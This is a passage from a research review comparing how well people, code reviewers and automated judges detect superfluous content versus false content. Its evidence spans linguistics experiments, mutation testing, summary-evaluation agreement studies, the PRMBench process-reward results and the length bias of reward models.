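| Irrelevant | His favourite shirt has two sleeves and a hole for the head. | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% |
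| False | He lists three things on the desk, and one of them is wrong. | 0.7% | 27.8% | 71.5% |

The adults gave full marks to 31% of the wordy answers but to fewer than 1% of the false ones. If the question had been yes-or-no, and everyone who chose silver had said yes, 97% of the wordy answers would have passed, compared with 28% of the false ones. A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the difference, because some of the false answers were long too.

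The adults who gave a gold medal to the roundabout description of a banana probably noticed that it was roundabout but didn't mind. Panzeri and Foppolo suggest that people tolerate faults that still let the listener understand what happened, which would explain why incomplete answers did so much worse than wordy ones. They add that Bruno also said plainly false things, so people may have saved their low marks for more harmful faults.

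The figure for wordy answers comes from only two items, or 72 judgements. Nobody could fix the banana answer by deleting part of it, because the whole description has to be replaced with a single word. The irrelevant answers are even less like padding, because they replaced the information the listener wanted, whereas a true but irrelevant sentence in a meeting summary is added to the useful information. The low marks for irrelevant answers therefore don't show that people would be equally strict about the sentence on Priya's forty complaints.

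### Overlooking the option to remove something

To judge whether a sentence is superfluous, a reader has to consider the text without it, and there is some evidence that people are slow to think of removing things. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), by Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and colleagues, reports eight experiments on how people change objects, ideas or situations to improve them. According to Nature Asia, the experiments had 1,153 participants in total and included tasks such as stabilising a Lego structure and improving a miniature golf course.

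Shape of Code's *Evolution has selected humans to prefer adding new features* (2025) describes a task in which participants had to make a pattern of green and white cells symmetrical by clicking cells to switch their colour. The pattern had a block of four green cells in the upper left corner only. Participants could remove the block with four clicks or add a matching block to each of the other three corners with twelve. Of 91 people, 73 added blocks and 18 removed the existing one.

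Fillon, Girandola and colleagues (2022), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes (2021): Replication and extension*, found a similar imbalance. Their participants proposed 1,155 ideas that added something and 297 that removed something, according to FORRT's atlas of replications, which lists the study as a successful replication. About 20% of the ideas were subtractive, matching the share of people who removed the green block.

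These experiments test which ideas people produce, not whether they detect faults. The people who added three green blocks hadn't missed a mistake, because the original block belonged in their finished pattern. At most, the results suggest that a reviewer asked to improve a summary will think first of what to add.

Even this tendency to add may be easy to counteract. Adams and colleagues found that people were more likely to notice that removing something would help when the task prompted them to consider removal, when they had several attempts, or when they had fewer other things to think about. An instruction to mark every sentence that could be cut is such a prompt, so we should expect the habit of adding to matter more in open-ended reviews than in experiments that ask people to look for superfluous content.

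People might also favour subtracting in some cases. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the study in the journal Nature, points out that removing something doesn't require a person to imagine anything new. When people think about how events could have turned out differently, they more often imagine undoing something they did than adding something they failed to do. Similarly, a reader of a summary can see a superfluous sentence on the page but has to imagine a missing one.

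### Code changes that do nothing

Programming offers a closer comparison, because programmers can look for faults and superfluous parts in the same code by sorting small changes to a program into two groups. Changes that don't affect the program's behaviour are called equivalent mutants, and they are often superfluous code. If someone adds "+0.0" to a calculation, for example, another programmer could usually delete it without anyone noticing. Changes that do affect behaviour are called killable, because some test can expose them. No procedure can sort the changes correctly for every program, but people might still do well on ordinary ones.

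*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) compares its experiment with an older one that used four COBOL programs. About 40% of the changes in the older experiment were equivalent, meaning that they did nothing. Competent programmers misjudged 33% of the equivalent changes but 12% of the killable ones, which did something. Out of every 100 changes, they failed to recognise about 13 of the 40 that did nothing and about 7 of the 60 that did something. The same people judged both kinds of change in the same programs, so this is good evidence that they missed more of the superfluous ones. This may be partly because programmers who aren't sure tend to assume that a change does something.

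Straubinger and colleagues studied five years of Code Defenders, a game that students at the University of Passau played in a software testing course. Attackers make small changes to a program, and defenders write tests to expose them. If a defender suspects that a change is equivalent, meaning that it doesn't affect the program's behavior, the attacker who made it has to write a test that exposes it or concede.

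For two of the programs, attackers also had to say whether each change they submitted was meant to be equivalent. Their answers were correct for more than 92% of the killable changes, but for only 64% of the equivalent changes in one program and 54% in the other. The COBOL experiment found a gap in the same direction. However, only about 13% of the changes to these two programs were equivalent, so a player who assumed that every change was killable would have been right most of the time.

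The researchers' best-known figure is that nearly two-thirds of players could not identify equivalent mutants accurately. It comes from the 1,000 cases in which an attacker conceded that a change did nothing. The attacker was right in only 342 of these cases, a precision of 34%. The players' mistake here was calling code superfluous when it wasn't, rather than overlooking superfluous code.

For example, one line originally checked whether a piece of text started with two hyphens, and a player changed it to check whether the text contained two hyphens anywhere. The program behaves differently only on unusual text such as "a--b", so a player who doesn't think of such input will reasonably conclude that the change is harmless.

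The two-thirds figure probably exaggerates how bad people are at this. Straubinger and colleagues recognise that some attackers may have conceded just to get on with the game, because they couldn't submit new changes until they had settled the dispute. One program also accounts for 379 of the 658 wrong concessions. In the other nine programs, attackers were right 287 times and wrong 279 times, which is still poor given that they were judging their own changes.

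Judging code changes carefully can take a long time. In *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) took 20 changes from each of seven Java programs, all undetected by the programs' tests, and classified them by hand. They called a change killable only if they could write a test that exposed it. Each change took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes. They classified 63 of the 140 changes (45%) as equivalent, meaning that the change didn't affect the program's behaviour.

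In one case, a change to a line that writes out data had no effect, although the line looks broken when read alone. The change could make a condition true when it should be false, but the program only evaluates the condition when a certain variable is true. Schuler and Zeller found that just one other place in the program sets that variable to true, and only if the same condition already holds. The condition is therefore always true by the time the program reaches the changed line. To be sure of this, they had to check everywhere that the program might set the variable.

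Schuler and Zeller don't give separate times for equivalent and killable changes, so we can't tell from the 15 minutes alone whether superfluous code takes longer to judge. But tests can catch killable changes without anyone having to read them, and the programs' tests had already caught 78% of the changes in the code they ran. No test can catch an equivalent change, so a person has to look at it unless some other tool recognises it. Better tests catch more of the killable changes, which leaves a larger share of equivalent ones for people to classify.

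### Which kind of difficulty each experiment supports

The experiments on language mainly support the claim that people penalise superfluous content less than false content. Davies and Katsos's first experiment and Panzeri and Foppolo's experiment with medals are the most relevant, because both included false statements for comparison. The raters weren't told how much brevity mattered in either experiment, so their leniency isn't necessarily a mistake. We also can't tell from an average rating whether everyone deducted a little or a few people deducted a lot, so we don't know how many people noticed the extra words.

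The COBOL experiment and the players' labels for their own changes support the claim that people miss more superfluous parts than faults, at least in code. The wrong concessions in Code Defenders are evidence that people are also too ready to call a part superfluous when they can't think of what it does.

The evidence on effort is mixed. Schuler and Zeller's study suggests that superfluous code takes up more human time because tests can't detect it. In Davies and Katsos's second experiment, unneeded adjectives slowed people down by half a second, but in the first, people took no longer over superfluous words than over false ones. Eye movements recorded by Engelhardt and colleagues show that extra words can slow a listener's understanding, but not that they are hard to detect. The experiments by Adams and colleagues don't directly show that superfluous content is harder to detect in any of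 the four senses, because nobody in them was looking for faults. None of this work compares how well judges agree about superfluous and false content.

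## Agreement among annotators of summaries

Researchers who grade summaries compare false and superfluous content, because they often have annotators judge both. Many score summaries on faithfulness (how well the source supports what the summary says), completeness (how much of the important content it includes) and conciseness (how well it leaves out everything else). False content lowers faithfulness, and superfluous content lowers conciseness. If people find it harder to settle what is superfluous than what is false, they should agree less about conciseness than about faithfulness.

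In 2024, automated judges agreed with human annotators less on conciseness than on faithfulness. Among human annotators, this gap in agreement is small or absent, at least once someone has decided what counts as important.

### Scoring a summary against key facts

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method that several later studies use in some form. A language model grades summaries using a list of key facts, short sentences that each state one important piece of information from the source. Either people or a language model can write the list. The grading model checks every summary sentence for factual errors, then matches each key fact to all the summary sentences from which a reader could infer it.

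Let D be the source, S the sentences of the summary and K the key facts. The three scores are

faithfulness(D, S) = sentences in S without a factual error / all sentences in S

completeness(K, S) = key facts in K that match at least one sentence / all key facts in K

conciseness(K, S) = sentences in S that match at least one key fact / all sentences in S.

Suppose the key facts for the five-sentence meeting summary are the team's decisions, and the team also made a fifth decision, to close the office on 6 April, which the summary leaves out.

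| Summary sentence | True? | Matching key fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The new booking page goes live on 3 March. | Yes | Launch date |
| 2. The team will hire a second support engineer. | Yes | New engineer |
| 3. The advertising budget rises to £12,000. | No | None |
| 4. Priya reported forty complaints about the old booking page in January. | Yes | None |
| 5. The weekly meeting moves to Tuesday. | Yes | New meeting day |

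Four of the five sentences are true, so faithfulness is 80%. The summary conveys three of the five key facts, so completeness is 60%. Three of the five sentences match a key fact, so conciseness is also 60%.

Sentence 3 lowers conciseness as well as faithfulness, because nobody can infer a budget of £10,000 from a sentence that gives £12,000. A low conciseness score can therefore come partly from sentences that should be corrected rather than cut.

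Repeating a fact also raises the score. If the summary had a sixth sentence, "Customers can start using the new booking page on 3 March", it would repeat the launch date but still count as a match, and conciseness would rise to 4 out of 6, or 67%. Padding inside a useful sentence doesn't lower the score, because one match is enough for the whole sentence to count.

The larger problem is that conciseness can't be calculated until someone chooses the key facts, K, whereas anyone with the transcript can work out faithfulness. If the manager decides that the forty complaints matter and adds them to K, the same summary's conciseness rises from 60% to 80%, because whether content is needed depends on how the task is specified.

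### Automated judges and people in 2024

Song and colleagues tested their method on human-labelled news summaries. No single dataset had labels for both truth and key facts, so they used FRANK for faithfulness and REALSumm for completeness and conciseness. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) provides labels for all three qualities on the same 2,025 summaries, drawn from nine kinds of text, from news and science fiction to meetings. Both teams scored summaries with GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, and calculated the correlation between its scores and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

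| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, key facts from people | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Song and colleagues, key facts from GPT-4 | – | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Lee and colleagues, average over nine kinds of text | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Annotators agreed least about conciseness in every row of the table. In Lee and colleagues' data, they agreed less about conciseness than about faithfulness for eight of the nine kinds of text, all except science fiction. Lee and colleagues conclude that conciseness could be harder to evaluate than the other two criteria.

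I would be careful with the 0.51, though.

The judge was given the same key facts that the human scores were based on, so it had to match facts to sentences but not decide which facts were important. The gap must therefore come from the matching or from the formula. A three-sentence summary has only four possible conciseness scores, so one different match moves the score by a third. Completeness is usually averaged over more items, which may be why it did better with the same matches. Chance variation in the judge's answers explains little of the gap, because its conciseness scores were nearly as stable over three runs (0.91) as its faithfulness scores (0.92).

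The comparison in Lee and colleagues' data has a different weakness, because their annotators saw a language model's verdict and reasons before deciding whether a sentence was true. The annotators rejected 19% of the errors the model had flagged. But a judge that is also a language model may match their labels partly because a similar model helped produce them.

Annotators in these studies agreed about equally well on whether a sentence was true and whether it matched a key fact. Lee and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for more than two annotators, of 0.60 for truth and 0.58 for key-fact matching. Across the nine kinds of text, the two alphas had a correlation of 0.89, and both tended to be lower for long or specialised texts such as medical papers. Agreement therefore seems to have depended more on the text than on the question. In the datasets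 that Song and colleagues used, agreement was 0.58 on truth and 0.66 on key-fact matching.

Lee and colleagues also report an agreement of 0.88 on whether the key facts were important, but this is weak evidence that people find importance easy to judge. GPT-4-turbo proposed the facts, other models shortened the list, and the annotators then approved 2,509 of the remaining 2,673, or 94%. Annotators who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. The 0.88 is also on a different scale, Gwet's AC1, which the researchers chose because it works better when answers are this lopsided.

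### Choosing what matters and looking it up

Two studies from 2026 come closer to separating the choice of key facts from the matching. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) required key facts for 1,800 conversations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed the facts, then reviewed its own list and rejected 4,759 as not essential. Four of the researchers reconsidered the rejected facts and restored 1,659 that the annotators unanimously considered key. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 overall, ranging from 0.45 for customer service to 0.67 for healthcare.

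This figure covers only facts on which the model's judgement had changed. These borderline cases are probably harder than average, so people might agree more on a full list. But the annotators saw the model's reasons for rejecting each fact, which may have pushed them towards the same answer. Nearly 26,000 of the 27,631 facts on the final list were added without human review.

Other annotators in the same study did the remaining two tasks on 120 summaries. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.86 for matching key facts to sentences and 0.63 for checking whether statements were true. Annotators therefore agreed about as much when choosing key facts as when checking truth, and much more when matching a finished list of key facts to sentences.

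In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) used reference minutes written by a person to determine what mattered in each meeting. They split the computer-generated minutes into single facts and gave two annotators three tasks, with 741 decisions in total. To judge conciseness, the annotators decided whether the writer of the reference minutes had thought a fact worth recording. Under the guidelines, for example, the fact that a meeting lasted two hours is unneeded if the reference minutes don't mention the length, even though it is true. A fact that only repeats another also counts as unneeded, so repetition is not rewarded as it was in the original formula.

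Kappa was 0.835 for conciseness, 0.799 for faithfulness and 0.791 for completeness. The first two are too close to rank, since their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.77 to 0.90 and from 0.71 to 0.87. There is no sign here that people agree less about superfluous content than about false content. Rarity doesn't explain this result, because the researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of facts that their automated judge had accepted and rejected, as far as the supply allowed.

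The agreement scores of 0.60 and 0.835 suggest that people disagree mainly about what is important, but can reliably identify what falls outside someone else's selection. The annotators in the second study compared a fact with a set of minutes, much as they compared it with the longer transcript to check whether it was true, so they didn't have to judge what a reader might want.

However, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of a fixed reference, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Zhou and colleagues had researchers judge borderline facts from many kinds of conversation and showed them a model's objections. Sood and colleagues covered only meetings, balanced their sample and gave annotators no such help. A finished list doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Lee and colleagues' annotators had one and still reached only 0.58, perhaps because they were crowd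 workers working with some very long and technical texts.

The agreement figure of 0.835 also doesn't measure disagreement between minute-takers. Some meetings in Sood and colleagues' data came with several sets of human minutes. For training, the researchers kept the set that overlapped most with the others, which was the longest set in 68 of 70 cases. If they had kept a shorter set, more facts would have counted as superfluous, and two annotators could have agreed just as well about those.

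Zhou and colleagues' results show how much conciseness scores can depend on the choice of authority. Scored against the researchers' own key facts, human-written summaries averaged 65% for conciseness, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Human summaries of meetings scored 47%, so on average more than half of their sentences matched nothing on the list. If the human summary had been the authority, as it was for Sood and colleagues, it would have scored close to 100% by definition. Zhou and colleagues conclude that human references are often poor. They may be right, since these summaries also scored only 82% on faithfulness, but the people who wrote them may also have differed from Gemini on what was worth including.

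### Ratings by the same people

The comparison is fairer when the same people judge both qualities without a list. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,820 sources, including novels, news and European laws. Three annotators read each source and rated six summaries of it from 1 to 5. Across five datasets, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 for faithfulness and from 0.70 to 0.76 for conciseness. Agreement on conciseness was lower in four of the five datasets, but only slightly lower on average (0.73, compared with 0.75 for faithfulness).

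The selection of annotators may have made the gap in agreement look smaller than it was. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their ratings to match an expert's closely on every quality. During the study, the researchers sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and excluded people whose ratings differed too much from the others'. This procedure removes careless annotators, but it also removes careful ones with unusual views about what a summary needs. The ratings also don't show which sentences an annotator objected to, so two people can both give a summary 3 for conciseness while objecting to different parts of it.

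The same study suggests that newer automated judges have less trouble with conciseness than GPT-4-turbo did. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the six summaries of each source. Their average rank correlation with human judgments was 0.71 for faithfulness and 0.66 for conciseness, and Claude did slightly better on conciseness. The 2024 studies used different statistics, so we can't say exactly how much the gap has shrunk.

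Sood and colleagues' results for their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, come closest to a count of missed faults. Where both annotators agreed on conciseness, the judge wrongly accepted 34 facts as worth recording (roughly 14% of the agreed cases) and wrongly rejected 5. Where they agreed on faithfulness, it wrongly accepted 32 (roughly 16%) and wrongly rejected 2. With a human reference to consult, this judge let through superfluous and unsupported facts at about the same rate.

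### When people disagree about what is true

Agreement on faithfulness can be poor too. When Lee and colleagues had people check facts without a model's verdicts, alpha was only 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when the annotators saw the verdicts and to 0.63 when they also saw the reasons. Lee and colleagues also list the agreement in earlier collections of fact-checked summaries. In the two that use dialogues, it was 0.40 for TofuEval, where linguists did the checking, and 0.49 for DiaSumFact. It was higher, at 0.64, for LongEval, which uses long documents.

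Some of this disagreement is about how closely a summary must match what was said. If someone in a meeting says "around 25 euros" and the summary gives exactly 25 euros, one reader may call it an error and another a fair paraphrase. Under Sood and colleagues' guidelines, annotators mark the exact figure as unsupported and reject a "decision" that the meeting only discussed as a proposal. Judgments of faithfulness therefore also depend on the rules chosen, and careful rules may be one reason their annotators agreed so well.

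A judge also needs to see the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. A judge who saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. The same judge found the error after seeing the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot.

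The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, then tested three judges on a large collection of claims that humans had labeled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

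A reference summary didn't make up for a missing source. On news articles, a judge given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither the summary nor the source. This makes sense because a good summary can easily leave out true statements. Sood and colleagues could use reference minutes to judge conciseness only because they had defined anything absent from the minutes as unneeded, but they couldn't have defined anything absent as false.

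If the source is available, though, a judge may need only a small part of it to find an error. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. They didn't test superfluous content, but a short extract would probably help less there, because confirming the forty complaints doesn't show whether they belong in the summary.

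### High agreement can hide missed content

These agreement figures measure how consistently annotators mark the same sentences, not how many of the superfluous sentences they find. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences are superfluous, and two annotators both mark only the same 10 obvious ones. Their kappa is 1, but each has missed half of the superfluous sentences. If two other annotators each find 16 and overlook a different 4, they agree on 92 of the 100 sentences. Their kappa is lower, at 0.70, although each has found 80% of the superfluous sentences.

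Annotators can also agree because they share a source of advice. Agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.63 in Lee and colleagues' test, but the rise alone doesn't show whether the model's reasons helped people find real errors or people tended to follow the model, including where it was wrong.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because annotators may have overlooked something or may disagree about what the reader needs. It does show that the labels are an unreliable standard for testing anyone else, since a judge who disagrees with one annotator may agree with the other. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting the superfluous content themselves.

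## Planted redundant and wrong steps in mathematical solutions

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted redundant steps and wrong steps in correct maths solutions, then gave both kinds to the same judges. (They are not the Song and Su who developed FineSurE.) Maths suits this comparison because the steps of a solution have a fairly clear purpose, which is to lead to the answer.

Most of the judges were process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use the scores to train models that reason step by step, or to pick the best of several solutions.

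### Planting the faults

Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection in which people had labelled every step, and asked GPT-4o to add one type of fault to each. For redundancy, it had to add steps that someone could remove without affecting the solution's correctness. For soundness, it added steps that contradict known facts, contradict other steps, use a rule that doesn't apply, or state something false with great confidence. The benchmark has about 757 solutions for each of these five types of fault. It also tests circular reasoning and sensitivity to details such as missing conditions.

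In one problem, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy or $1.50 in the United States, and the question is what 1,000,000 lire is worth. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000 to get $1,250. The redundant version repeats the division to confirm it and later double-checks the multiplication. One wrong version adds a 10% transaction fee that the problem never mentions and gets $1,375.

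Redundant steps make up about 13% of the steps in the solutions where they were planted, and wrong steps make up about 14% in theirs, so a difference in rarity can't explain the results.

Five volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark. They judged more than 92% of the changes to be reasonable examples of the intended fault, and more than 98% to be different from the original solution. But they did not check the steps that GPT-4o had left alone, and some of those are superfluous too. For example, the original gelato solution ends with "That's the final answer" and then states the answer again. A worked example in the instructions for some of the judges gives this last line the highest redundancy score, but the benchmark's redundant version counts it as a good step, so a judge that follows the example will lose marks.

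Some of the "wrong" labels are also questionable. In a problem about a product of cosines, one step marked as wrong is the standard formula for adding two sines, which is true but doesn't help because the solution needs a product. If many of the steps marked as wrong are true but useless, the benchmark will understate how much better judges are at finding false steps than redundant ones.

### What a score near 50 means

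The benchmark's main measure, the PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for recognising good steps and one for recognising faulty steps. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The PRMScore is a weighted sum of the two, and the published figures match equal weights:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for good steps + ½ × F1 for faulty steps.

If 13 of 100 steps are redundant, a judge that approves all 100 has an F1 of 93% for good steps and 0% for redundant ones, for an average score of 46.5. A judge that tosses a coin for each step scores about 42, although Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50. A judge that scores near 50 therefore does little better than one that approves everything.

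The table shows these scores and the share of planted steps that each judge flagged. The ranges in the last column cover the four types of wrong step.

| Judge | Redundancy score | Soundness score | Redundant steps flagged | Wrong steps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open process reward models, average | 50.5 | 60.0 | 18% | 40–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 73.9 | 5% | 51–64% |
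| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 53% | 66–84% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 70.9 | 70% | 55–80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2 | 67.3 | 42% | 69–88% |
| People | 80.2 | 84.3 | – | – |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best of the open process reward models at finding wrong steps, but it rarely flagged redundant ones. Given 100 steps, 13 redundant and 87 good, it would flag fewer than one of the redundant steps and about two of the good ones.

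The researchers instructed three general language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini, to act as critics. Gemini missed 58% of the redundant steps and only 12% to 31% of the wrong ones, but its scores for the two tasks were almost equal because it raised far fewer false alarms when looking for redundancy. If "harder to detect" means that a judge misses more, redundant steps were harder for Gemini.

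GPT-4o, by contrast, flagged too many steps. It found 70% of the redundant steps, about the same share as it found of the wrong ones, but it also flagged a third of the good steps in the same solutions. According to the answer key, about three-quarters of its flags were mistakes, though some of these may have been on lines like "That's the final answer", which could in fact be cut. GPT-4o may also have found the planted steps easier to recognise because it wrote them.

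### Judges trained to look for something else

The scores may be low because most process reward models learn to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and a redundant step is correct. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a common way to label training data without human help. A language model finishes a partial solution several times, and a program scores the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. In the gelato solution, the model is just as likely to reach $1,250 after the step that confirms the division, so that redundant step gets a good label.

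This explanation fits the Qwen model's results well. If the model treated redundant steps as correct, it would flag very few of them, and it flagged very few. In that case, its score of 50.4 is not evidence that redundant steps are hard to detect, any more than a fact-checker's approval of the sentence about Priya's forty complaints is evidence that superfluous sentences are.

ReasonEval offers a partial check, because Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, built it to score redundancy as well as validity. They trained it on the human labels in PRM800K, which divide steps into positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (incorrect). For each step, ReasonEval estimates the probability of each label, and then

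validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the repeated division. The step's validity is then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and its redundancy is 0.6, so the model can rate a step as both correct and useless.

Even so, ReasonEval was worse at detecting redundant steps than wrong ones in its developers' own test. The test measured AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is guessing. Across seven versions of the model, AUC was 67% to 72% for redundant steps and 80% to 93% for wrong ones. If anything, redundant steps should have been easier to detect, because they came from the same collection as the training data, while the wrong steps came from solutions in a less familiar style.

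Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the "inherent ambiguity" of redundancy. In line with this, a stronger model didn't help, since the largest version was the best at finding wrong steps but the worst at finding redundant ones. Another reason they suggest is that developers of the underlying models care more about correct solutions than efficient ones.

ReasonEval's results on PRMBench are mixed. The smaller of the two versions tested scored 61.0 on redundancy and 63.9 on soundness, and flagged about a quarter of the planted steps, whether redundant or wrong. The larger version scored 54.8 on redundancy and 63.0 on soundness. It also flagged a quarter of the redundant steps, but 62% to 73% of the wrong ones.

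On an additional set of science problems, both versions scored higher on redundancy than on soundness in biology, chemistry and physics. In biology, the smaller version scored 74.5 on redundancy and 70.4 on soundness, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 42.8 on redundancy and 80.6 on soundness. Whether redundant or unsound steps are harder for a model to detect can therefore depend on what it has learned to look for.

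The general language models were instructed to give every step a separate redundancy score, from "critical" to "completely redundant". The four proprietary models still averaged lower on redundancy (64.6) than on soundness (70.5). Their gap of about 6 points was smaller than the gap of nearly 10 for the open process reward models, so asking about redundancy seems to help.

Researchers rely on such judges to measure superfluous reasoning. For example, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses ReasonEval-7B to show that its training method produces less redundant reasoning than a rival method. A judge that misses most redundant steps can still rank two methods correctly, but only if it misses a similar share from both.

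### Attempts to build better judges

Training a judge to analyze correctness more carefully doesn't seem to help it detect redundancy. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, trained a model to write an analysis of each step before answering yes or no to whether the step is correct. A final round of training, which rewarded analyses that led to the right verdict, raised its score on soundness (finding wrong steps) from 66.4 to 71.2, but its redundancy score barely changed, from 52.7 to 52.2.

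Lee, Hong and Lee tried a training signal that sounds better suited to redundancy. They label a step by how much it moves a language model towards the correct answer A and away from wrong answers. For a question q and a step s, the label is

[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − the average of [log p(W | q, s) − log p(W | q)] over several wrong answers W.

A step that changes none of these probabilities gets a label of zero, so the researchers expect the method to penalise redundant steps. Their best model, which also uses the older labelling method for the first step, scored 51.3 on redundancy and 62.3 on soundness. A model trained only with the older method on the same solutions scored 37.6 and 36.9. The new labels thus raised the soundness score by almost twice as much as the redundancy score.

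The formula may miss redundant steps because it compares the question alone with the question plus one step, leaving out the steps in between. In the gelato solution, calculating 0.00125 makes $1,250 more likely. When the solution repeats the calculation, the repeat gets the same score because the comparison doesn't include the first one. A label for redundancy would have to measure what a step adds to the steps already there, just as the removal test has to take the surrounding text into account.

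Some process reward models reward superfluous text. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened solution steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them at greater length, without changing their meaning or correctness. The same process reward model gave the longer versions higher scores than the originals. This length bias in scoring single steps is similar to the one that judges of whole answers show.

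Their remedy, also called CoLD, adjusts the original score r as follows:

adjusted score = σ(b) × (r − c) − αℓ.

The value b comes from a second model trained to detect signs of wordiness, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The length of the step is ℓ, and c and α set the strength of the corrections. Zheng and colleagues used the adjusted scores to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. When Llama 3 70B wrote the solutions, average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. With two weaker solvers, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

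These results suggest that the extra length had been distorting the judge's scores. They don't show that the corrected judge can identify unnecessary steps, since a penalty on length also lowers the scores of long steps that are necessary.

### Newer models

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 200 PRMBench items per category. Its "simplicity" category combines redundancy with circular reasoning. The table shows the share of steps each model classified correctly and how often it found the first faulty step.

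| Model | Steps correct: simplicity | Steps correct: soundness | First fault found: simplicity | First fault found: soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 74% | 84% | 64% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67% | 70% | 57% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77% | 84% | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 84% | 72% | 71% |

All four newer models classified steps less accurately for simplicity, by 3 to 13 percentage points and about 8 on average. The gap averaged about 7 points for the four proprietary models in the original study, so there is no sign that it has narrowed. The comparison is rough because the instructions and samples differed. The newer models are also small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

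Telling the models the correct answer made no consistent difference in either category. In the simplicity category, it raised DeepSeek's step accuracy from 77% to 82% but lowered GPT-5.4-nano's from 67% to 62%. The lack of a consistent difference makes sense for redundancy, because an answer of $1,250 doesn't show which steps a solution needs to reach it.

### The judges and the task

PRMBench provides strong evidence that judges trained to check correctness miss redundant steps. It is weaker evidence that redundancy is inherently harder to detect, because the gap shrinks when models are told to look for redundancy and sometimes reverses in ReasonEval's results. Something other than training may still contribute to the gap, since most models instructed to score redundancy did worse on it than on errors.

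Human results would be the best evidence about the task, but there are few of them. Three volunteers each took three of the nine types of fault and judged 50 solutions per type. That means one person per type, so the score of 80.2 for redundancy may reflect one volunteer's ability. Scores for the four types of wrong step ranged from 81.3 to 86.1, so the lowest was only about a point above redundancy. People may find redundant steps slightly harder to detect, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

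Even in maths, redundant steps are hard to detect partly because whether a step is redundant depends on the solution's purpose. Xia and colleagues found that one family of models scored high on redundancy because its solutions often began by restating the problem, which ReasonEval counts as no progress. A pupil learning the method might find the restatement useful. Double-checking a multiplication also looks superfluous only to a reader who already knows the first result was right.

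## Reward models and language-model judges given padded answers

Most reward models give a single score to a whole answer, unlike the step-level graders tested on maths. They usually learn from people's choices between two answers, which don't show which sentences were unnecessary. In many datasets of these choices, people preferred the longer answer more than half the time, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

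### Learning from pairs of answers

An annotator reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Training then pushes the reward model to give the chosen answer the higher score. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, set out the usual method, which relies on the Bradley-Terry model. (This is a different Wang from HelpSteer2's.) For a question q and answers A and B with scores r, it says that

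P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the difference in scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of one point means 73%. Each pair in the training data contributes a loss of

−log σ(r(q, chosen) − r(q, rejected)),

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. If the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it is one point behind, the loss is 1.31.

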